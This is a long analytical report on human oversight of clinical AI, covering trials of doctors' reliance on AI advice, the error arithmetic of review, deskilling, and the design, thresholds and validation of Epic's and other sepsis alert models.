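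Physicians' control was tested hardest in the 48 decisions where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. When they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When they judged that at least one citation did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have read the citations more generously. Careful reviewers ought to check sources, but here checking seems to have misled physicians as well as helped them.

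Wrong advice did less damage in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell with AI in 32 observations, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. Accuracy improved with AI more often than it fell.

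Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), asked experts whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments, AI advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon right judgements more often, but it did make their estimates less accurate. The advice must have been wrong in at least 7% of these assessments, compared with about 2% in the lung trial, so the experts had more chances to follow bad advice.

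### When the advice is right

Clinicians also dismiss software that could help them. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found doctors ignore between 49% and 96% of medication alerts that interrupt them. Doctors may be right to ignore many of those alerts, so a better test is one in which researchers know how good the advice is.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors six cases adapted from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. Without knowing which group each doctor was in, graders scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored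 92%.

Doctors ignoring correct answers may be only part of the explanation. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own, so some doctors probably never saw advice that good. The 92% also comes from a secondary analysis of three runs on the same six cases. In a later trial from the same line of research, doctors used GPT-4 for decisions about patient care. *AI Consilium* reports that they scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

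Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined the question more directly in *First, do NOHARM*, using doctors' chat transcripts. In their study, since updated with newer models, 101 US generalists wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor worked on some cases with conventional resources and on others with GPT-5.4 or with any tool they liked. AI assistance improved the plans, but they still scored below those the leading models wrote alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the doctor then left out of the plan. If the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's recommendations in the chats alone.

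These doctors made little use of the software. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and some never opened it. The scoring also rewards completeness, and Wu and colleagues accept that doctors may not have thought it their job to spell out every piece of counselling or follow-up. A doctor may leave a recommendation out of a written plan but still act on it in practice.

The study also shows a weakness in asking someone to approve a finished plan. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors. A reviewer can spot a dangerous drug by reading the plan, but she has to think of a missing test herself. An incomplete plan may look as convincing as a complete one, especially if the software is usually right.

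Some overrides are reasonable, though. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed 24 doctors at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary decision support systems. Many wanted the final say, some because they needed to understand the decision and some to protect their professional autonomy. One doctor objected to being blocked because "I always want to do what I want." Another said that software may recommend the treatment with the best published evidence when the doctor gets better results for the patient with a technique she knows well. A study that scores answers against a fixed key would count her override as an error.

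### The arithmetic of review

Since a reviewer can both remove errors and add them, whether review makes a system safer depends on the balance. Suppose the software errs at rate *e*. The reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors she misses, and the second counts those she introduces. Suppose the software errs in 2% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but overturns 1% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the software makes 200 errors and she catches 100. She also wrongly overturns 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs. That leaves 198 errors, a rate of 1.98%, so 10,000 reviews prevent a net two errors.

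| Software's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.98% |
| 2% | 20% | 1% | 2.58% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 1.18% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 20% | 50% | 1% | 10.8% |

Review lowers the error rate only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the software's error rate and *d* and *f* are the shares of wrong and correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. If the software errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. If it errs in 20%, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely. More accurate software therefore needs a more discriminating reviewer, and someone who reduced errors with one version may add them with a better one.

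The CORA study's published counts allow a check with real doctors. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (34%), and with a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where CORA was right (10.4%). They were about three times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a correct one, but needed to be more than seven times as likely for their review to reduce errors. Their final error rate was 17.4%, higher than CORA's own. At these rates, review would have helped only if CORA had been wrong on more than about 24% of the questions.

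However, the same physicians' error rate fell from 29.2% when they answered unaided to 17.4% when they used the software. The formula compares reviewed software with unreviewed software, so it helps in deciding whether to remove the doctor, but not whether to give the doctor the software. CORA's advantage may also be smaller in a clinic, because the questions came from public benchmarks that could have been in its language model's training data.

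The formula assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer, and that the reviewer's rates stay the same whatever the software's error rate. The last assumption is doubtful because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, so *d* could fall as the software improves. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the reviewer caught would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduced, review in the 2% example would prevent far more harm than it caused, even though it barely changed the number of errors. The harms could well differ this much for a normal chest X-ray report, where a wrong override may lead to an unnecessary scan, but a missed error may leave a cancer untreated.

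Review also helps more when reviewers focus on the cases where errors are common. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain half of its 200 errors. If the reviewer checks only those, she catches 50 errors and introduces nine. The total falls to 159, which is better than reviewing everything and takes a tenth of the work. Someone could still check a sample of the remaining cases.

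Some software can sort its outputs this way, at least on past records. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, ran a program called Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions. It gives a probability for every option it considers and records each step. The program diagnosed 86.5% of the admissions correctly. It was right on 98.5% of the half in which it was most confident, and wrong on about a quarter of the rest. A reviewer should therefore concentrate on the less confident half, although she would then miss four errors in the confident half, each of which the researchers traced to a single imaging report. Nobody has yet tested whether doctors catch more errors using the program's records.

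### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability to catch errors can also decline with time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out such growths. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

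If the doctors had come to rely on the software, they may have become worse at searching without it. But the study was observational. It compared different patients before and after centres adopted the software, with no comparison group of centres that had never adopted it. Differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the decline. The study covered only about three months on either side, so it cannot show whether the decline continues or whether practice without the software reverses it.

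The result is worrying because a clinician who can no longer find an adenoma unaided is less likely to notice when the software misses one. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says oversight is meaningful only if clinicians can carry on safely when the system is unavailable. A hospital could measure this by having doctors do some examinations without the software, though those patients would forgo any benefit it brings.

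### Is human review mostly symbolic?

Results like these have led some critics to doubt human oversight altogether. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, argues that such oversight is more symbolic reassurance than protection, and that it often turns into superficial checks and quick approvals. It gives three reasons. AI can spread existing inequities on a new scale. Oversight that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. And clinicians' working conditions leave them little room to question an output. In many poorer countries, clinicians see so many patients that constant review is unrealistic and may even add to the risk.

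The second reason is that some errors can't be seen in a single case, however carefully a clinician reviews it. If software slightly underestimates the risk for one group of patients each time, every output may look reasonable, and only someone who compares many outputs can see the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects one report, from systemic oversight, in which somebody monitors many cases and can have the system retrained. A third layer covers compliance with rules and contracts. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to do so.

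W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation safely and effectively, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

However, "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. The physicians using CORA resisted its wrong answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they had been right, and corrected nearly five times as many errors as they introduced into their own answers. Defenders of review can reply that most experiments tested doctors with a standard interface, and that a better one would improve review. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that software could show the probability of each output, and that users should learn how it reasons and feel accountable for their own decisions.

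*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained in AI. Each doctor evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

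That is a useful gain, perhaps half as large as the amount by which planted errors reduced the performance of the doctors in Pakistan, although the two trials used different models and different people. But the doctors who improved did so because other software flagged where to look. If all the models make the same error, the light may stay green, and models can probably detect planted errors more easily than errors they share.

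Changing the order of work can also help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the software each analysed the case, and the software then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, those who saw the software's analysis first scored 85% and those who had to answer before seeing it scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources alone.

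The trial used the same cases and scoring as the earlier one by Goh and colleagues, in which ordinary access to GPT-4 had brought no clear benefit. GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, and doctors without it also scored about the same in both, so the new workflow is a plausible cause of the improvement. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Neither workflow clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Since nobody planted errors in the advice, the trial is mainly evidence that doctors can make better use of good advice, and it provides much less evidence about whether they can resist bad advice.

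Software may not provide an independent check if it is given the doctor's diagnoses first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the software's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the software did. The doctor's diagnoses seem to have influenced the software's list, so a doctor who asks for a second opinion may get some of her own diagnoses back. An obvious remedy would be to withhold her diagnoses until the software has produced its list.

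All of these trials used written cases that already contained the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by testing suggestions that appeared while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, but it also found a sign of overreliance. It is not yet known whether better interfaces still help when a real clinic is running late.

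### Four conditions for oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen (2026) set four conditions for human judgement to protect patients, in a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises. The reviewing clinician must have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

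Reviewers need more than a general awareness that AI makes mistakes. The doctors in Pakistan knew this and still followed planted errors. Reviewers also need to know where the particular system tends to fail, but an endoscopist, for example, usually cannot inspect the training data or detect by herself that the incoming data have changed. The time available for review depends on staffing and on how many outputs one person must approve. Formal authority to overrule the software can still be weak if a clinician expects blame for using it.

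Clinicians who are monitoring the software may still be unable to intervene, because the right to reject its outputs doesn't help when it fails to produce one, such as a sepsis alert.

These conditions seem necessary, but the experiments suggest they are not sufficient. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, full authority to reject ChatGPT's advice and other resources to check it against. They did not have to consult ChatGPT at all, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. A hospital that meets all four conditions would therefore still need to measure how often its reviewers catch errors and how often they introduce them, which it could do by slipping cases with known answers into the queue.

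A clinician can supply few of these conditions alone, so how much she can correct depends heavily on decisions the hospital and the developer make before she sees a result. The hospital determines how many cases she reviews in an hour and whether anyone measures her performance. The developer determines whether the screen shows how uncertain a result is and whether her answer influences the software's answer.

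## What do developers and hospitals settle before a clinician sees the result?

Before a clinician sees an alert, the developer has chosen what the software predicts, which data it uses, what the screen shows and often a default threshold. The hospital has bought the product and decided whether to test it on its own patients, who receives the alerts and how many staff can answer them. A clinician who disagrees with one of these choices cannot change it by overriding a single alert.

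### What the software predicts

A developer has to turn a clinical purpose into a prediction target, which is something a computer can learn to predict from records. The choice of target can determine who gets care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm, which affected millions of people, predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was.

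Cost is a convenient target because health systems already record it and sicker people tend to cost more. However, because access to care is unequal, the US system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Black patients therefore got lower scores than equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

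This bias could arise without anyone intending it. A hospital that checked only how well the scores predicted costs could have concluded that the algorithm worked. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, so an audit needs to measure patients' need for care by something other than the outcome the developer chose to predict.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who evaluated the first version of Epic's sepsis model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic defined sepsis using cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are a poor record of who had the condition. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict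 the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. This target poorly represented patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed, for whom an alert is most useful.

The model's use of antibiotic orders as input made this worse. Other developers use data that reflect what clinicians already suspect. Bayesian Health's sepsis software, which the FDA cleared in April 2026, draws on 115 items from the patient's record, including medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, according to the copy of the FDA's summary in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026). These data may well improve the predictions, but an alert adds little once clinicians have started to act, so a hospital needs to know the accuracy of predictions made before then.

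When Epic released a second version in 2022, it changed the target to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction in a patient with a suspected infection. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic says that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, and that doctors from leading healthcare organisations helped it choose the new target. Like San Diego's definition, the new target still leaves out sepsis that nobody treated, because researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records usually count an infection as suspected only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics.

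### Where to set the threshold

Before staff can use a probability to decide when to act, someone has to compare the harm of a false alarm, C_FP (for false positive), with the harm of a missed case, C_FN (for false negative). Let *p* be the probability that the patient is developing sepsis.

If staff act, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If they do nothing, they are wrong with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is better when

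*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so staff should act when

*p* > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

| How many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

A hospital that acts once the predicted probability reaches *t* behaves as if a missed case were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A committee that has never discussed this ratio can therefore calculate it from the threshold and ask whether its members would defend it.

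Medical evidence supplies part of the ratio, such as how much a delay in treatment raises the risk of death and how often antibiotics cause harm. The rest is a judgement about whose losses count and by how much. A miss harms the patient with sepsis. A false alarm interrupts a nurse, makes her other patients wait, and may lead to a patient getting unnecessary antibiotics. The hospital pays for the staff. The ratio reflects the values of whoever sets the threshold, or of the developer if the hospital keeps the default, and these people usually bear few of the consequences.

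The formula needs a true probability, which many products do not provide. Epic's second version gives a score from 0 to 100 that ranks patients by risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues tested it at 25, the threshold Epic recommended for an initial evaluation, and found sepsis in only 14.5% of the hospital stays that reached that score. Before applying the formula, a hospital has to work out from its own records how often patients with each score develop the condition.

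C_FN should also include only the harm that acting on the alert could prevent. If the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, the alert prevents very little, however sick the patient is. The harm done by a false alarm also varies. The hundredth in a week may do more harm than the first, because by then staff may have begun to ignore true alarms.

Hospitals that catch the same share of cases can still accept different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms. In Wong and colleagues' study of the second version, each of the four health systems used the cutoff score that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Counting each hospital stay once, this led to about seven false alarms for every true one at the University of Michigan and about three at Oregon Health & Science University. A team that copied the 60% target from Oregon to Michigan would accept more than twice as many false alarms for each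 case it caught.

The same threshold can also work very differently for different groups of patients. Tuttle and colleagues found that at a threshold of 25, Epic's software caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger ones. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the 35% is uncertain, but some difference is to be expected because sepsis was ten times as common among the older patients.

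If the scores tracked real risk equally well at every age, a hospital that considered a missed case equally bad at every age would use a single threshold. Some might object that a young patient stands to lose more years of life, which would justify a lower threshold for the young. Others would reject weighing patients' lives by age. Data can't settle this disagreement, and a hospital that uses one threshold has taken a side in it.

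### What the screen shows

The developer also decides how much of the calculation the clinician sees. Bayesian Health's software shows a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High" and summarizes the clinical factors that may have contributed. A flag is quick to read but does not distinguish a patient who barely crossed the threshold from one far above it. A numerical score carries more information, but a nurse who sees 25 on a scale of 100 could easily mistake it for a 25% chance of sepsis.

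A clinician could also take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the second version of its model during the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those early scores vary too much. According to Wong and colleagues, between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site began in that hour without a blood count, so there was no reliable prediction beforehand. San Diego's COMPOSER is more transparent, returning "indeterminate" for cases it cannot assess.

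### When the product runs on someone else's model

Some newer products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may have trained. In that case, the product's developer writes the instructions, chooses the medical sources and designs the screen, but the model's supplier decides how the model behaves and when to replace it. The supplier therefore influences clinical outputs, although the clinician and the hospital may never deal with it.

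Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, offer a theory of how responsibility is divided in such chains. They distinguish the place where people use a system from the place where an organisation keeps the evidence, reviews the output and answers for it. Software makes it easy to move the place of use to an outside company, but the other tasks may have to stay where they are. Whether they can move depends on how costly it is to check an output and how far one organisation can transfer responsibility to another.

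On this theory, a hospital could buy a tool that extracts dates from scanned letters as a simple component, since staff can check the dates with little effort. A treatment recommendation is harder to check, and the hospital cannot easily pass on responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar would expect the hospital to keep control of the review and the final approval, even if it bought other parts of the process. The theory is plausible, but they support it with illustrations instead of data, so it does not show what hospitals do.

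They also describe a problem they call rule debt, in which an instruction to a language model, such as when to escalate a case or how to summarise a medical message, can work as a policy even though nobody has adopted it as one. The instruction may have no owner, no record of earlier versions and no test results. The organisation remains responsible for the decisions but has lost the controls that its older software provided. A hospital would normally ask who approved a change to an alert threshold, and changing a sentence in a prompt could have the same effect on patients.

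In San Diego's newer sepsis alert, a language model examines the cases with middling scores and helps determine which of them reach the nurse. If an outside supplier updated a model used in this way, some patients might stop triggering alerts even though nobody at the hospital had changed a threshold. The hospital would have run its earlier tests on a version no longer in use.

A hospital can reduce this risk if the product stays on a fixed version of the foundation model and the hospital gets notice before that version changes. It can then rerun a saved set of past cases on the new version and compare the results. It also needs a fallback for when the supplier withdraws the model. In the sepsis example, the fallback could be a simple threshold. But a hospital that buys from the product's developer may have no contract with the model's supplier, so it depends on the developer to obtain these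 terms.

### Whether to buy: the Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model is the best-documented example of a hospital's choices. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan. The sepsis model came as part of Epic's electronic record, which made it easy to adopt. Hospitals also had a reason to want one, because federal agencies judge them on sepsis.

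Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked this claim with records from the University of Michigan's own hospitals. They used a definition of sepsis close to the one that federal agencies use, and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63. Their counts, together with the one that follows from them in the fourth row, show what this would have meant on the wards if the hospital had alerted staff at a score of 6 or more:

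| Hospital stays, December 2018 to October 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With both sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis, an alert and no timely antibiotics from clinicians | 183 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. In most of the cases the model caught, clinicians were already giving antibiotics in time. If the alert benefited only the other 183 patients, staff would have had to evaluate 38 patients for each one whose treatment they might have sped up.

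The threshold calculation helps judge whether this was worthwhile. If every true alert helps, evaluating the flagged patients is worthwhile on average when a missed case is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If only those 183 alerts help, a missed case has to be more than about 37 times as bad. A hospital might accept even the higher figure, since sepsis kills and a quick evaluation takes little effort. But it could not have learned from the developer's AUC that it faced this choice.

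Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. It said the low threshold they had picked would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

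Epic's point about thresholds is sound. An interruption does less harm when it reaches a team whose job is to respond, so the formula sets a lower threshold for that team. But the choice of threshold does not explain the model's poor accuracy. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and at a higher one the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a different choice could not have closed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

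The definition of sepsis explains more of the gap. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it used an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning. A developer's figure can thus be correct but measure something other than what the hospital wants to know. Before buying, a hospital needs to know how the developer defined a case and whether it counted predictions made after treatment began.

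Other hospitals got widely varying results with the first version. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a random alert would have been about as good at identifying patients without sepsis in two county emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters in nine hospitals, where performance also varied by hospital. A good result elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that a model will work for a particular hospital's patients.

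### What changed in the second version

Besides the new definition of sepsis, Epic changed the type of model and allowed each hospital to fine-tune it on its own past patients. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. The second combines many decision trees, so it can pick up cases where one factor matters only in the presence of another. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems, with both set to catch 60% of cases:

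| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged stays that involved sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site and threshold. It also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Where the model was right, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site.

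These results are much better, but the study did not measure whether the alert reduces deaths. All four health systems had fine-tuned the model, so a hospital that skips this step may get worse results. Staff would still have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Many hospitals have not switched. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. That was about three years after Epic released the second version and four years after the Michigan study. A hospital may have good reasons to delay, such as a lack of staff to do the fine-tuning. But because the hospital decides when to install a new version, a developer can correct a model without the correction reaching patients.

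### Who receives the alert and how many people can answer it

The same model can do more good in one workflow than in another. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that a 2021 independent study by MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University found that Epic's early warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes, without more harm from overtreatment. The study appears to be a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, in which the alert went to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians.

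This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Michigan study, because the two measured different things. The Michigan researchers measured how well the scores identified patients with sepsis in past records from the whole hospital. The MetroHealth researchers tested whether patients did better when particular staff in one department received a warning. Even an inaccurate alert may help if the recipient can quickly tell which warnings are real and get antibiotics to the patient, while an accurate one will do little if the recipient cannot act on it.

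Bayesian Health's software has better reported results and is used differently. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it as the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five US hospitals, in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts.

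That figure measures the software and the clinicians' response together, while the Michigan study tested scores alone. The software also may not have caused the whole difference. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, or on wards with more staff, and those patients might have done better anyway. A randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

The FDA's summary allows a closer comparison of accuracy. In 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, Bayesian Health's software flagged 79.4% of the patients with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. Sepsis occurred in about 3% of encounters, and 11.7% of the flags were correct. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% for Epic's first version, which counts each patient once, because one of Bayesian Health's patients can have several flags. Counted by patient, Bayesian Health's results imply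 that roughly one flagged patient in five had sepsis. Its software therefore found a much larger share of sepsis cases than Epic's first version, with fewer false alarms per case found, although the studies used different patients and different ways of deciding who had sepsis.

Developers also choose which patients the software monitors. An earlier FDA-authorised product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, makes one prediction for each patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian Health's software runs continuously for adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. This lets it catch patients nobody is worried about, but it also produces more false alarms because sepsis is rare among the patients it monitors.

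The hospital then needs enough people to respond. Michigan's 6,971 flagged stays over 319 days come to about 22 a day. If each evaluation took 15 minutes, an illustrative assumption, staff would spend five and a half hours a day on them. They would find two or three patients with sepsis a day, and about four a week whose antibiotics were late. If a hospital turns on the alert without providing those hours, staff will have less time for other patients.

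### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Hospitals often skip local testing of sepsis tools, as Wong and colleagues note. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals may be more exposed to models that nobody has checked locally.

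The survey relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could count a quick check as a test. How a hospital does the test can also change the result. Tuttle and colleagues analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The common method gives each stay one score. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 by that method.

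The other method judges each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This method gave an AUC of 0.62 and about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the first method. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the common method overstates the model's performance. It discards false alarms that come long before a patient's sepsis, and patients without sepsis tend to leave sooner, so the software has less time to raise false alarms about them. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its results depend on the time window researchers choose, so a hospital would do well to use both.

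A hospital should also test the whole workflow, including any rule for silencing repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing because it reduces interruptions, but in the Boston simulation it brought the model's performance close to chance. Silencing can make an alert both easier to tolerate and less useful, and a hospital can find out which effect matters more by simulating its own rule on past data.

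The best time to test the model is before launch, while it runs silently with its alerts hidden from staff. Once staff see the alerts, they may order more cultures and antibiotics for flagged patients. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so they can make the model look more accurate than it is. But if staff treat a flagged patient early enough to prevent organ damage, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a poor model or switch off a helpful one, so it also needs to track outcomes such as deaths and the time to antibiotics.

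In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advised healthcare organisations to set up AI governance, assess risks and bias, monitor quality after launch, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance also covers data security and telling patients about AI. They planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. The guidance covers most of the right subjects, but it leaves the hard choices, such as the ratio of false alarms to missed cases, to each hospital, and small hospitals may lack the analysts to carry it out.

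### What a hospital can inspect and when it can stop

A hospital's ability to test a model depends partly on the information its contract allows it to see. To measure accuracy, the hospital needs each patient's scores and their times, including for patients who never triggered an alert. Without these scores, it can count false alarms but not missed cases. To investigate a bias like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found, it also needs to know what the model was trained to predict.

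Epic and its critics disagree about how open the sepsis model is. The Michigan researchers worried that a proprietary model is opaque, while Epic told Jercich that its customers have "complete transparency". Both may be right if customers can see details that outsiders cannot. Even for the second version, Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees as their source for the company's internal accuracy results. A hospital deciding whether to buy should be able to read such results in writing and share its own findings with other hospitals.

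Singh argued for more open-source models that hospitals can easily validate, and turn off if they aren't useful. Turning a model off is harder once staff rely on its alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but could not, because the hospitals depended on them for patient care. A hospital therefore needs to decide before launch what result would lead it to turn the model off, who has the authority to do so, and how staff will look for sepsis without it.

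## What do regulators control?

Before a hospital can buy a medical device, a regulator has usually decided that the developer may sell it. For software, the regulator decides whether the product is a device at all, which uses to allow, how much evidence to require and which later changes need a new review. It rarely chooses a hospital's alert threshold or the number of nurses who answer the alerts. Other public bodies exercise control too. For example, US states decide who may practise medicine, and public insurers decide which services to pay for.

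### What the FDA decides about a product

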